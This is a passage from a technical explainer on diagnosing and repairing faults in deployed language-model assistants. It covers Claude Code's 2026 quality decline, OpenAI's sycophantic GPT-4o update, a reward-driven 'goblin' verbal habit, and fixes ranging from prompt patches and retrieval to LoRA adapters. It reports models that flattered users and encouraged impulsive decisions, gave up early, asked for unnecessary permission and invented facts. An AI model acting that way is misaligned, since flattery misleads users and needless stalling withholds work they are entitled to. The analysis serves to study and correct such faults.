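Users had investigated the decline before Anthropic published its account. The best-known analysis appeared on GitHub under an account that reporters linked to Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chip company AMD. It covered 6,852 session files, 17,871 blocks of reasoning and 234,760 tool calls, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints*. Its main finding, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*, was that between late February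 and early March Claude went from reading several files before it changed anything to editing much sooner.

Laurenzo's team also used a script that detected when Claude gave up early, avoided responsibility or asked for unnecessary permission. TechRadar reports that these events rose from none in early March to about ten a day afterwards. A count like this is much more useful to an investigator than a complaint that the model seems lazy, because it shows when the behaviour began.

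Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied on Hacker News (as bcherny) that Claude Code had begun hiding the model's reasoning in February, so stored transcripts contained less of it even though the model reasoned as before. This is a serious objection to any measurement of how long the model reasoned. It matters less for the change from reading to editing, which the analysis could measure from tool calls. Another weakness, noted in PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'*, is that Claude generated the report. The data also came from a single team, whose work may have changed over those months.

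Cherny then examined five transcripts from another user. Writing as bcherny, he said the logs showed high effort on every request, which ruled out the lower default as the cause. The turns in which Claude invented facts, such as a version number, contained no reasoning, while the turns with long reasoning were correct. He therefore suspected adaptive thinking, a feature that lets the model decide how much to reason, and suggested switching it off.

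The user tried reversing the suspected cause this way and still reported similar failures, though somebody else wrote that it made a huge difference. Anthropic's April account doesn't mention adaptive thinking, and the earliest cause it lists dates from 4 March. Laurenzo's team placed the start of the decline in February, when adaptive thinking became the default. InfoQ considers the reported symptoms a close match for Anthropic's three causes, but those causes can't explain anything that happened in February.

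Complaints may also have causes outside the product. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) mentions habituation, where people get used to a tool and notice more of its flaws. Writing about the 2025 faults, Willison observed that complaints of declining quality often turn out to be unfounded. After Anthropic's account appeared, he acknowledged that the 2026 complaints had a basis.

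Many users objected more to the response than to the faults. Rajesh Jethwa, the technology chief of a software consultancy, told LeadDev that publishing the account was constructive but came about seven weeks after the first change. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*, reports that some users felt "gaslit" because Anthropic had at first implied that nothing was wrong. The company denied that it hadn't been transparent, saying it had documented the causes in full. It also denied suspicions that it had made the product worse to save computing power, but outsiders can't check this.

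Dave Kennedy, head of the security firm TrustedSec, said his team had measured a 47% drop in code quality. Nolan also cites tests by the security company Veracode, in which Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of tasks, compared with 51% for the older Opus 4.1. Veracode compared different models rather than the same product before and after a change, so its figures don't show whether quality declined in March.

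### A sycophantic update at OpenAI, April 2025

In both Anthropic incidents, the weights stayed the same. In April 2025, OpenAI changed the weights themselves when it updated GPT-4o, the main model in ChatGPT at the time. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, agreed with their doubts and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives this timeline:

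- Thursday 24 April: OpenAI starts to release the update, and completes the release the next day.
- Sunday 27 April: After two days of monitoring, staff conclude that the behaviour is unacceptable and change the system prompt that night to reduce the harm.
- Monday 28 April: OpenAI starts to restore the previous version, which takes about 24 hours.

The update combined several changes to training, including new ways to use feedback, memory and recent data. Each had looked beneficial on its own. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

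For example, suppose an honest reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the main signal counts for 90% of the reward and user ratings for 10%, the honest reply gets the higher reward, 0.76 to 0.63. If the main signal's weight falls to 60% and that of user ratings rises to 40%, the flattering reply gets the higher reward, 0.72 to 0.64. Training then makes flattering replies more likely, even though each reply's scores on the two signals are unchanged.

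OpenAI's explanation is plausible, but the company called it an early assessment and published no test in which it retrained the model leaving out one change at a time. The rollback confirmed that something in the update was at fault but did not show which part. When an update changes a model's weights, testing its parts separately can mean repeating the training, which is much more expensive than removing a line from a prompt.

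Before release, the fixed evaluations generally gave favourable results, and users seemed to like the new model in an A/B test, which compares two versions by giving them to different groups. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but their more specific concerns were about tone and style. None of the evaluations that could have stopped the release measured sycophancy. OpenAI decided to trust the users' reactions and later called this the wrong decision.

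The A/B test was a poor check on this fault because, like the new reward signal, it relied on users' ratings. A model that had learned to earn approval by flattery would do well on both. An operator who adjusts an assistant to improve a rating needs a separate measure to judge the result. OpenAI responded by adding sycophancy tests to its release process and committing to block releases over behaviour problems even when the metrics are good.

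### Goblins at OpenAI, November 2025 to April 2026

The clearest example of slice-based diagnosis concerns a trivial fault. After OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that it was too familiar in conversation. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) recounts that the company looked for verbal habits, and that a safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked for those words to be included. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% and of "gremlin" by 52%. The increase didn't seem alarming, and its cause remained unknown.

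The words became more common still with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI investigated again. This time it compared groups of users. ChatGPT offered a choice of personalities, one of which was called "Nerdy" and had a system prompt that asked for playful language. Nerdy replies made up 2.5% of all replies but contained 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". The average number of mentions per reply was therefore about 78 times as high as in other replies:

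$$\frac{66.7/2.5}{33.3/97.5} \approx 78$$

The prompt explained part of this, but not why the habit grew from one model to the next. OpenAI compared outputs its models had produced during reinforcement learning that mentioned goblins or gremlins with other outputs for the same task. The reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy personality gave higher scores to the outputs with these words in 76.2% of the datasets.

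A third of the mentions of goblins still appeared outside the Nerdy personality. OpenAI tracked mentions with and without the Nerdy prompt during training and found that both rose by nearly the same proportion. The habit had evidently spread beyond the situations where training rewarded it. Reusing outputs could then amplify it, because developers often use a model's own replies as examples for supervised fine-tuning. If rewarded replies contain more goblins, the next round of training examples will too. OpenAI found many examples containing goblins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, along with an excess of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

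OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, after which GPT-5.4 Thinking used creature words less often. It also removed the reward signal and filtered these words out of its training data. But OpenAI had begun training GPT-5.5 before it found the cause, and GPT-5.5 used the words more than GPT-5.4 even though it never had a Nerdy option. *OpenAI's 'goblin' problem* in The Indian Express quotes users who noticed that GPT-5.5 called software bugs gremlins. OpenAI added an instruction against mentioning creatures to its programming tool Codex. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* reports that people found this instruction before the company had explained it.

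The evidence that the reward signal was the cause is strong but incomplete. The fall in March shows only that removing a talkative personality removes its mentions of goblins. OpenAI doesn't report a decisive test, which would compare models trained with and without the signal but otherwise identically. Its case relies on the agreement between the slice, the reward scores and the trend during training.

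### Where the faults lay and who noticed them

| Incident | Location of the fault | First signs | Why the usual figures missed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, 2025 | Serving code | Users' complaints | Small slices on several platforms, and a model that often recovered |
| Claude Code, 2026 | Claude Code's harness: its default effort setting, its handling of past reasoning and its system prompt | Users' complaints | Different users affected at different times |
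| GPT-4o, 2025 | Weights, after post-training | Unease among expert testers, then use after release | Ratings rewarded the fault |
| Goblins, 2025–26 | Weights, after post-training | Users' complaints and a safety researcher | Rare, mostly harmless words that no test counted |

In two of the four incidents, the fault was in the weights, but four cases that companies chose to publish are too few and too selective to estimate a general rate. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) found that infrastructure was the main cause of the incidents it examined at Microsoft. A cloud service's incident records probably contain more outages than subtly wrong answers, so they are likely to understate the share of faults in the weights.

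People noticed all four problems before any automated test detected them. Apart from the GPT-4o problem, they were also hard to see in overall averages, because a fault confined to a small share of cases barely changes an average. The GPT-4o update affected ChatGPT broadly, and OpenAI recognised the problem within days. Anthropic made its first fix for the routing fault 30 days after the fault began. The brevity instruction lasted only four days, but Anthropic was already investigating when it added the instruction.

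Where a fault was also affected how easily the company could remove it. Anthropic could reverse a setting or a line of text, and OpenAI could restore the old GPT-4o because it still had the weights. The goblins persisted after their original cause was removed because they had already entered the training data for the next model.

### Estimating which repair will help most

Engineers often find several faults at once and can't repair them all immediately. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, October 2026) proposes a way to estimate how much each repair would improve a model's performance before anyone makes it. Its main example is a music service whose model predicts which customers will cancel.

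Suppose the data suddenly contain many customers who seem to have stopped listening. People may actually be listening less, in which case more of them will cancel. Or the software may have failed to match customers with their listening records and filled the gaps with zeros, in which case they are no more likely to cancel than before. The two situations can look the same in the data but need different repairs.

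The method starts with older data for which the right answers are known. It uses records from the live system, such as the share of failed matches, to reproduce each current fault in the old data. If customers' ages are now missing in 60% of cases, it deletes 60% of the old ages and fills the gaps exactly as the live software does. It then gives each old customer a weight

$$w = \frac{P_{\text{now}}(A)}{P_{\text{old}}(A)}$$

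where $A$ stands for characteristics that the faults haven't affected, such as country. This makes the old data resemble the current mix of customers. Finally, it runs the model twice, once with all the faults and once with a single fault repaired. The difference in performance is the estimated gain from that repair.

Suppose half the old customers were Dutch and half German, but now 20% are Dutch and 80% German. A faulty model is right for 90% of Dutch customers and 70% of German ones. Repairing the fault would raise these figures to 91% and 85%. In the old mix, the repair would add 8 percentage points to overall accuracy, from 80% to 88%. In the current mix, it would add 12.2 points, from 74% to 86.2%.

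Leest and colleagues tested the method on 12 benchmark datasets and on three prediction tasks over time (cancelled subscriptions, trip durations and unpaid loans). They introduced the faults themselves, so they knew the true gain from each repair. For missing data in the subscription task, the estimated gain in accuracy was off by 0.87 percentage points on average, compared with 1.55 without the adjustment for the mix of customers and 2.35 for simply assuming no gain. The adjustment reduced the average error for every combination of dataset, fault and performance measure that they reported.

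In a 12-week simulation with five faults, the most noticeable fault was not always the one most worth repairing. In week 6, many customer profiles failed to load, but repairing this would have helped little. Correcting a changed list of payment types would have helped most. In week 12, updating old listening data would have lowered the F1 score. The method also missed a sharp decline in week 8, when the cancellation rate nearly doubled for reasons the researchers couldn't establish.

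The experiments did not test the method on text. They used only tables and excluded the text columns from the loan data. All but one also assumed that engineers had already identified the faults. The exception left some faults unidentified and gave less accurate estimates.

The basic idea might still help the operator of a refund assistant. The operator could take 500 old conversations, reproduce an outdated policy page and a fault that cuts off long inputs, and rerun the assistant with each problem fixed in turn. The music service can reuse its old labels because whether a customer cancelled doesn't depend on what the model predicted, but the refund assistant would write new replies on every run, and a person or an LLM judge would have to grade them each time. In longer conversations, a different first reply would also have led the customer to write something else, so the rest of the old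 conversation would no longer fit.

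## Corrections that leave the model's weights unchanged

Engineers can often correct a failure without retraining the model once they have found its cause. Suppose that last week a large online shop shortened its refund period from ten working days to five for items returned from 1 October 2026 onwards. Its assistant still quotes ten, because the model's training text and the shop's old policy page both give that figure. The table lists six possible corrections, roughly from fastest to slowest, with approximate times for a small team.

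| Correction | Time needed | Does it correct the refund answer today? | Does it cover other wordings of the question? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollback | Minutes for a prompt or code | No, the old version also says ten | No |
| New line in the system prompt | Minutes, plus testing | Usually | Mostly |
| Corrected policy page | Minutes to hours | Yes, if the search finds the page | Only wordings for which the search finds it |
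| Output check | Hours to days | It can block or repair "ten days" | Yes, if it also recognises "two weeks" |
| Lookup in a table | Days to build, then minutes per change | Yes, once built | Yes, if the system recognises a refund question |
| Routing | Minutes if a tested alternative exists | A person who knows the new rule can answer; another model probably can't | Yes, if the system recognises a refund question |

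All six corrections leave the weights unchanged, so without them the model would still tend to answer "ten". The error can return if somebody deletes the line from the prompt or the search misses the new page.

### Rollback

A rollback returns the prompt, code, documents or model to an earlier version. It corrects faults that a recent change introduced, and engineers can use it before they understand the fault. It doesn't help with the refund period, because that fault came from a change in the shop's policy rather than in the assistant. If somebody had already put the new period in the prompt, rolling the prompt back to fix an unrelated fault could restore the old period.

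A rollback also removes every improvement that came with the faulty change. The restored parts have to work with the rest of the system, so an old prompt may fail if it refers to a tool that engineers have since renamed. Restoring weights can take longer than restoring a prompt, as OpenAI found with GPT-4o. An operator who rents a model can return to an older version only while the provider still offers it.

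### Prompt patches

The shop could add a line to the system prompt: "Refunds take five working days for items returned from 1 October 2026." The next request would include this line, however the customer words the question. *Configuration, Not Conscience* (2026), a study of system prompts, describes them as product teams' main control over a language system.

A line in a prompt has no fixed scope, unlike a condition in a program, so an instruction about refunds can alter other answers. Suppose the model gives "ten" a probability of 0.7 and "five" 0.2 when a customer asks about refunds, and the new line raises the logit of "five" by 2. This multiplies the odds of "five" by $e^2$, or 7.4, and its probability becomes

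$$\frac{0.2 \times 7.4}{0.2 \times 7.4 + 0.8} \approx 0.65$$

Suppose another customer asks how long delivery takes. The model assigns a probability of 0.7 to the right answer, "three", and again assigns 0.2 to "five". If the line has the same effect here, "five" becomes the most probable answer and the assistant gets the delivery time wrong. Post-training teaches models to apply instructions where they are relevant, so the side effect is usually much smaller, but it is rarely zero.

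Adding requirements to a prompt can also make a model less reliable at following them. In *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025), average accuracy on the stated requirements fell as their number grew, especially with smaller models. But when developers updated their models, accuracy fell by more than 20% on 5.9% of unstated requirements, almost twice the share among stated ones. A team therefore has to choose which requirements are worth stating. Each line also adds a little cost and delay to every request, although *A Taxonomy of Prompt Defects in LLM Systems* (2025) notes that providers can reuse their computation for fixed text at the start of a prompt.

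A patch often reduces a fault without removing it. In *Calling the AI bluff*, a test by the AI-agent marketplace Earn Honest Dollar, 16 models extracted fields from web pages on which some fields were missing. The models invented 70.7% of the missing values without an instruction not to guess, and 20.2% with it. With the instruction, the rate ranged from one in 36 for Gemini 3.8 Flash to 19 in 36 for Solar Pro 4. Each model had only one run, so small differences between models mean little. The test scored only pages where the field was missing, so it didn't measure whether the instruction also made models leave out values that were there.

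### Corrected documents and the steps of retrieval

If the assistant searches the shop's documents, correcting the policy page is usually better than adding to the prompt, because the new text enters the input only when a question calls for it. A typical system works like this:

1. Software splits the documents into passages, and an embedding model turns each passage into a vector.
2. When a question arrives, the same model turns it into a vector.
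3. The software compares the question's vector $q$ with each passage's vector $d$, usually by cosine similarity:

$$\text{sim}(q,d) = \frac{q \cdot d}{\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert d\rVert}$$

4. It copies the most similar passages, often three to five, into the model's input.
5. The model writes an answer from the question, the passages and its instructions.

A correction can fail at step 4 because the passage never reaches the model. *DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) tested retrieval on questions about the video game Minecraft, combining embeddings with keyword search and retrieving five passages per question. The search returned the right passage for 91% of 700 questions whose answers were in the collection. The shop can test this step without calling the language model by writing 50 versions of the refund question, including "where's my money?" and some in Arabic, and checking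 whether the new page is among the results each time.

Operators also have to remove the old page, or a search may still return it. The old and new pages differ by only a word or two, so their vectors are almost the same, and cosine similarity ignores dates. Copies of the old rule may remain in help articles, and a cache may keep returning old search results.

*In RAG We Trust?* (Fasolino, 2026) measured the effect of false passages on a small Llama model that received three passages per question. Altering one passage made the model lose 35.7% of the answers it had previously got right, and altering all three made it lose 72.0%. In many of these cases, it declined to answer instead of repeating the false statement. The test used only 37 different questions, so the percentages are imprecise, but one outdated passage among accurate ones could clearly cause the model to lose correct answers.

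### When a document contradicts what the model learned

Even if the search finds the right page, the model might still answer with the figure it learned in training. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) asked five models 450 factual questions, mostly about films, books and music, and put a one-sentence document with a different answer in front of each question. In a second condition, the model had already given its own answer earlier in the conversation. For 100 of the questions, he also told the models which source to use. The table gives the share of cases in which each model followed the document.

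| Model | Document alone | After the model had answered | Told to use only the document | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 85% | 100% | 8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 84% | 100% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98% | 96% | 100% | 12% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96% | 53% | 100% | 71% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 85% | 73% | 100% | 51% |

These results are encouraging for the shop, since a corrected page and an instruction to rely on it would usually override the model's existing knowledge. They somewhat overstate how easily a document does this, because the models answered only 40% to 62% of the questions correctly without one and may have had no firm answer to override on many of the others. Once Claude had committed to an answer, it switched in 95% of cases for obscure subjects but only 72% for popular ones.

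The second condition resembles what may happen after a correction, when a customer who heard "ten days" in the morning asks again that afternoon in the same conversation. The model's input then contains both the new page and its own earlier answer, so the model is more likely to repeat "ten". The shop could start a new session for such customers, or have the software add a note that the earlier figure was wrong.

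Facts that change may also be harder to override. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that documents influenced models least on changeable or disputed facts, and that a fact's popularity mattered less. Jeripity Venkata found the opposite, but he measured changeability by counting edits to a subject's entry in the Wikidata database, and most of his facts were stable. A refund period can change, so the shop has reason to test it specifically.

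Always trusting the document isn't safe either, because documents can be wrong or contradict each other. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) cites a finding that 57% of web queries retrieve contradictory paragraphs. It proposes using Bayes' rule to weigh the document against the model's learned answer, starting from how often documents are right in that system. If exactly one source is right whenever they disagree, and it is the shop's own page in 95% of such cases, the odds start at 19 to 1 for the page. If other evidence, such as the model's confidence, favours the learned answer by 4 to 1, the odds are still 4.75 to 1 for the page, a probability of 83%. For web pages that are right in only 60% of disagreements, the same evidence would reduce the probability to 27%. An instruction to use only the documents therefore suits the shop's policy pages much better than a search of the open web.

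### When the search finds nothing relevant

A search that ranks passages by similarity always returns something, even if no document contains the answer. Thakur and colleagues studied this with 300 questions about features added to the Minecraft documentation after their collection ended, so the right response was to admit that the information was missing. They tested 27 models, some with reasoning both on and off, for 40 configurations in total.

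A single retrieval of five passages increased the share of correct admissions in 38 of the 40 configurations, compared with no retrieval. One question was about how much protection copper horse armour gives. The passages listed leather, iron, gold and diamond armour, and Google's Gemma 4 31B replied that they didn't contain the answer. Qwen3 32B answered that copper horse armour wasn't a recognised item and would give zero points, an error that Thakur and colleagues call a premise denial. A shop's AI assistant could make the same mistake by telling a customer that a refund option launched yesterday doesn't exist.

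When models could ask for up to two further rounds of retrieval, they correctly admitted that a question was unanswerable significantly less often in 30 of the 40 configurations. Average accuracy on answerable questions hardly changed, rising from 68.5% to 69.3%. Engineers who add retrieval steps to find more answers should therefore also test the system on questions that have no answer.

A strict instruction can prevent a model from inventing answers, but it can also block correct ones. Fasolino told the small Llama model to answer only from the passages and gave it three irrelevant ones. It declined to answer in all 147 runs, although it was right 83.7% of the time when it had no passages and could answer from its training. Declining is much better than quoting an outdated refund period, but it would be needlessly unhelpful if a user asked how to wash a wool jumper.

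Passages that almost answer a question are more dangerous than irrelevant ones. In *CLADE* (2026), small models received biomedical questions with accurate passages that named only a broad category, such as a family of diseases instead of the disease. They declined to answer 13.8 percentage points less often than with passages that mentioned neither the category nor the specific answer. Similarly, a page saying only that refund periods vary could prompt the assistant to supply a figure from memory.

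Instructing a model to decline when evidence is poor doesn't solve the problem of outdated pages. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) tested small models on passages in which the right answer had been replaced with a plausible wrong one. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) summarises such work as showing that an instruction to abstain works well when evidence is missing but not when it is misleading. An old policy page looks just as authoritative as a new one, so it gives the model no cue to decline.

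### Output checks

An output check examines each live reply before the customer sees it, using the same kind of exact test that engineers run before release. freeCodeCamp's *How to Build Reliable AI Systems* recommends using ordinary code to check both the model's input and its output. In the refund example, the check would extract the refund period from the reply and compare it with the current policy. If they differ, the check can block the reply, correct the period or have the model write a new reply.

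As in testing, a separate numeric field is easier to check than the wording, since a search for "ten days" would miss "two weeks".

Repairs also add delay and cost. *A Near-Zero LLM Failure Rate Can Still Hide a Heavy Repair Load*, by the model-benchmarking company Fronset, reports that MiniMax M2.5 failed outright in only 0.4% of attempts, but another 34.3% of its outputs needed repair. Each repair is a second call to a model, so repairs would increase this pipeline's calls by about a third. Claude Sonnet 5.5's outputs were usable without repair in 98.1% of attempts.

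When a check rejects "ten days", simply asking the model to try again may produce "ten days" again. The request for a new reply should include the reason for the rejection and the current figure.

### Voting and self-correction

Many teams try to correct errors without any outside information. In voting, a program samples several answers and keeps the most common one. In self-correction, the model reviews and revises its own answer. InfoQ's *LLM Reliability Layers Under Test* benchmarked six reliability layers, which are steps added to a pipeline to catch errors. Voting and self-correction failed to recover accuracy and only withheld doubtful records. Deterministic checks did better than paid models, and the quality of the initial extraction limited how well the whole pipeline could perform.

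Withholding records can raise accuracy while reducing useful output. Suppose a system extracts 1,000 records, of which 900 are right, and a checking step withholds 80, of which 60 are wrong. Of the 920 records left, 880 are right, so accuracy rises from 90% to 95.7%, but the operator has 20 fewer correct records. InfoQ therefore recommends tracking yield, the amount of usable output, rather than accuracy alone.

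Voting makes the model's most common answer even more likely, whether or not it is correct. If the model outputs "five" in 70% of samples, the majority of five samples will be "five" 84% of the time. If it outputs "five" in only 30%, the majority will be "five" 16% of the time, so voting makes a correct refund answer less likely. Hazy Research's *Weaver* (2025) reports that, on difficult science questions, Llama 3.3 70B produced the right answer at least once in 100 samples for 82.8% of the questions, but majority voting was right on 45.5%, only slightly more than the 42.9% for a single sample.

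Self-correction helps only if it repairs more answers than it spoils. Let $a$ be the original accuracy, $r$ the share of wrong answers that the review repairs and $s$ the share of right answers that it spoils. The new accuracy is

$$a(1-s) + (1-a)r$$

If a model is 90% accurate, a review that repairs 30% of its errors and spoils 5% of its right answers lowers accuracy to 88.5%. At 90% accuracy, the repair rate must be more than nine times the spoiling rate for the review to raise accuracy. Strong models may also repair a smaller share of their errors. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) cites work by Li in which weaker models corrected their own errors at a higher rate than stronger ones, whose remaining errors were harder to correct.

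Research on self-correction is more mixed than InfoQ's result suggests. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) found significant gains with and without outside resources, though the gains were more stable with them. In *Self-Correction Bench* (2025), models corrected errors from outside more readily than errors in their own output. Adding "Wait" after the model's mistake reduced this gap by 89.3% on average, which suggests that the models could have corrected many of their own errors but didn't start to. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) warns that some earlier gains depended on feedback that revealed whether the answer was right, which a live system doesn't have.

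The most likely explanation for the mixed results is that a model needs outside information to notice some errors but not others. It can find an arithmetic mistake by redoing the sum, because the question contains everything it needs. But it can't work out that a shop changed its policy last week. If it reviewed its refund answer, it would probably confirm "ten", but it could correct the answer if the review included the current policy page.

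### Lookups in place of generation

With a lookup, the model no longer generates the refund period. It only identifies that the customer is asking about a refund. Ordinary code then reads the period from a table, and the serving software inserts it into the reply. Microsoft (2026) describes a pipeline built on this principle, in which software copies known fields, such as severity, directly from the input and the model makes only the decisions that need judgement. A unit test can then check that the copied value equals the original in every record.

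Flavio Copes' *Don't let the LLM do the math* is a developer's account of an app that compares the prices of online services. The app stores each price with the date from which it applies, and an administrator can change a price without releasing new code. The refund assistant also has to account for dates, because an item returned on 29 September falls under the old ten-day rule and one returned on 5 October under the new five-day rule. Code that selects the rule by return date handles both correctly, while a prompt containing only "refunds take five days" would be wrong for the earlier return.

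Building the lookup takes longer than editing a page, and the lookup covers only facts that fit in a table. It also fails if the model answers an indirect question, such as "will I have the money by Friday?", without using the lookup. An output check that rejects any refund period without a matching lookup would catch many of these cases. A wrong entry in the table would reach every customer, but engineers could find and correct it in one place.

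### Routing to another model or a person

The operator can also send difficult requests to a second model. This helps when the first is unavailable or consistently poor at a task, but the second will lack last week's refund policy unless it receives the same corrected page. Models also tend to make similar mistakes. Tech Trenches cites a study of more than 350 models in which, on one dataset, two models agreed 60% of the time when both were wrong. *Beyond Self-Checking* reports a correlation of 0.54 between models from different families and 0.77 within a family, so a model from another developer is the better choice for checking the first model's answers.

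Switching to a second model is a fast remedy only if that model has already passed the operator's tests with its own version of the prompt. In June 2026 Anthropic switched off its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for all users after an export directive from the US Commerce Department. Fable 5 took 19 days to return to GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant. Keeping a tested alternative means maintaining two sets of prompts and evaluations, which Tech Trenches expects most teams to avoid until they have lost a model. The switching software is also a risk. LiteLLM is a widely used program for directing requests to different providers, and in October 2026 attackers published a version of it that stole credentials.

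Sending refund questions to employees works immediately if the employees know the new rule and aren't relying on the old policy page themselves. The shop needs a classifier to recognise those questions, and some customers will have to wait. If the shop has 10,000 conversations a week, 20% of them are about refunds and each transfer costs €2, the transfers cost €4,000 a week. That may be acceptable for the day or two it takes to correct the page.

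## Corrections that change the model's weights

An operator can supply a new fact, such as a changed refund period, in a prompt or on a policy page, but this may not fix a habitual error or add a missing skill. Suppose the shop's assistant keeps counting Monday to Friday as working days for customers whose weekend is Friday and Saturday, even though its system prompt contains the right rule. If engineers have traced the error to the model's weights, they can correct it in three ways. Retraining continues the model's training on corrected data or with corrected rewards. An adapter adds a small set of new weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Model editing computes a direct change to selected weights, usually to replace a single fact. All three require access to the weights or a provider that offers such changes as a service.

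### Repairing shared embeddings through their data

Engineers were patching self-supervised models through their training data before today's assistants existed. In *Bootleg*, Orr, Leszczynski and colleagues (2020) trained a model to decide what a name refers to, a task called entity disambiguation. In "Where is Lincoln in Logan County?", for example, "Lincoln" is a town in Illinois, not the president or the city in Nebraska. The training was self-supervised because links between Wikipedia pages supplied the right answers.

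An earlier kind of model did well on famous things and badly on rare ones. The researchers estimated that it had to see something about 100 times to reach an F1 score of 60. Giving it that many examples of everything in the Wikidata database would have taken 1,500 times as much text as Wikipedia contains. They changed the data and the training instead:

- They added structured facts, such as that something is a town or lies in a certain county, so the model could apply what it had learned about other towns to a rare one.
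- During training they often hid the embedding of the thing itself, especially if it was rare, so the model had to learn from the structured facts. This added 13.6 points on things absent from the training data, compared with standard methods.
- They labelled more of the text automatically. An estimated 68% of the names in Wikipedia had no link, so a program marked pronouns and alternative names on a page as references to its subject. This added 2.6 points on absent things.

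| How often the thing occurred in training | F1 of the earlier model | F1 of Bootleg |
|---|---|---|
| All | 85.9 | 91.3 |
| 11 to 1,000 times | 79.3 | 87.3 |
| Ten times or fewer | 27.8 | 69.0 |
| Never | 18.5 | 68.5 |

The repair also caused errors in some easy cases. Of the examples that the earlier model got right and Bootleg got wrong, 28% contained the exact title of the correct Wikipedia page.

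The researchers then added Bootleg's embeddings to a factual question-answering product that ran on Apple's Overton system. Apple let them publish only the F1 score with the embeddings divided by the score without them. In English this ratio was 1.08, which would raise a score of 80 to 86.4. In Spanish it was 1.03 overall and 1.17 for rare entities, and in German it was 1.00 overall and 1.03 for rare entities.

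In their 2021 tutorial, Orr and colleagues called this work a proof of concept for repairing many products through one shared embedding. The product test supports no more than that, because it compared a product with and without Bootleg's embeddings and did not compare a faulty embedding with a repaired one. The tutorial left open how engineers should pass a repaired embedding on to the products that use it.

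### Retraining on corrected examples or rewards

To correct the working-day error with examples, the shop collects conversations in which the model itself caused the error, writes the right replies and continues training on them with the usual next-token loss. To correct it with rewards, the shop has the model write several replies to each question and uses a program to check the date in each. Training then makes the better replies more likely.

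GRPO, a common method of this second kind, compares each reply with other replies to the same question. In its simplest form, it subtracts the average score from each reply's score. The result determines how strongly training raises or lowers that reply's probability. Suppose two of eight replies have the right date and score 1, and the rest score 0. The average is 0.25, so the right replies get +0.75 and the wrong ones get −0.25. If all eight are wrong, every reply gets 0 after the subtraction, and the model learns nothing from the question.

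Rewards can therefore reinforce only what the model already does some of the time. If it counts correctly in 20% of replies, 83% of groups of eight replies will contain at least one correct count. If it counts correctly once in 1,000 replies, only 0.8% of groups will.

*How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (Tan, Du and Feng, 2026) compared training on examples with GRPO, which trains on rewards, using a task in which some answers contained a secret number. Training on examples stored 92% of the information in two-digit secrets and 60% of the information in eight-digit ones. GRPO stored none, because the model rarely or never generated the right number. An arbitrary fact, such as a new phone number for the returns desk, therefore has to be taught with examples, while rewards suit a skill that the model applies unreliably.

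Training on examples can also create a privacy risk, because a shop that trains on old conversations may store customers' account numbers in the weights along with the correction. In the experiment, training on examples stored about three times as much information specific to those examples as GRPO did at the same accuracy on three-digit addition.

Retraining can also remove the cause of a fault, as when OpenAI withdrew the reward that had led to its models' goblins. But according to Saberidokht, retraining takes weeks, so a bug can persist until the next release. Retraining also changes weights that other answers depend on, so the model may lose abilities, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. A common precaution is to mix the corrections with examples that the model already handles well.

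### Low-rank adapters

An adapter limits how many numbers the training can change. The most common type, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, replaces a weight matrix $W$ with

$$W' = W + \frac{a}{r}BA$$

where $r$ is the rank and $a$ a fixed scale. If $W$ has $d_{\text{out}}$ rows and $d_{\text{in}}$ columns, $B$ has $d_{\text{out}}$ rows and $r$ columns, and $A$ has $r$ rows and $d_{\text{in}}$ columns. Training changes only $A$ and $B$, which together contain $r(d_{\text{in}} + d_{\text{out}})$ numbers. A matrix with 4,096 rows and columns has 16.8 million weights, while a rank-16 adapter for it has 131,072, or 0.8% as many.

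With a rank of 1, $A$ is a single row and $B$ a single column. $A$ measures how much of one pattern the input contains, and the adapter moves the output in the direction of $B$ in proportion to that amount. Suppose $A$ is (1, 0), $B$ is (0, 2) and the scale is 1. The adapter then adds (0, 6) to the output for the input (3, 5) and nothing to the output for (0, 5), which doesn't contain the pattern. A higher rank provides more such pairs.

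Engineers can keep $A$ and $B$ in a small separate file, load it only for some requests, and remove it to restore the original model. They can also add $BA$ to $W$ permanently, which saves computation but applies the change to every request.

### Airbnb's micro adapters

Saberidokht describes how Airbnb uses small adapters as quick repairs. On a model with eight billion weights, an adapter with a rank of a few hundred takes days to train. For a specific bug, engineers instead train a "micro adapter" with a rank below 50, which takes less than an hour on one GPU. They place it on top of a larger shared adapter, whose weights stay the same.

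Before Airbnb releases a micro adapter, it must confirm that the adapter doesn't make answers worse in areas that experts have reviewed, and people must check any outputs with high uncertainty. Airbnb first releases the adapter to a small share of traffic, with automatic rollback. The whole process takes no more than a day.

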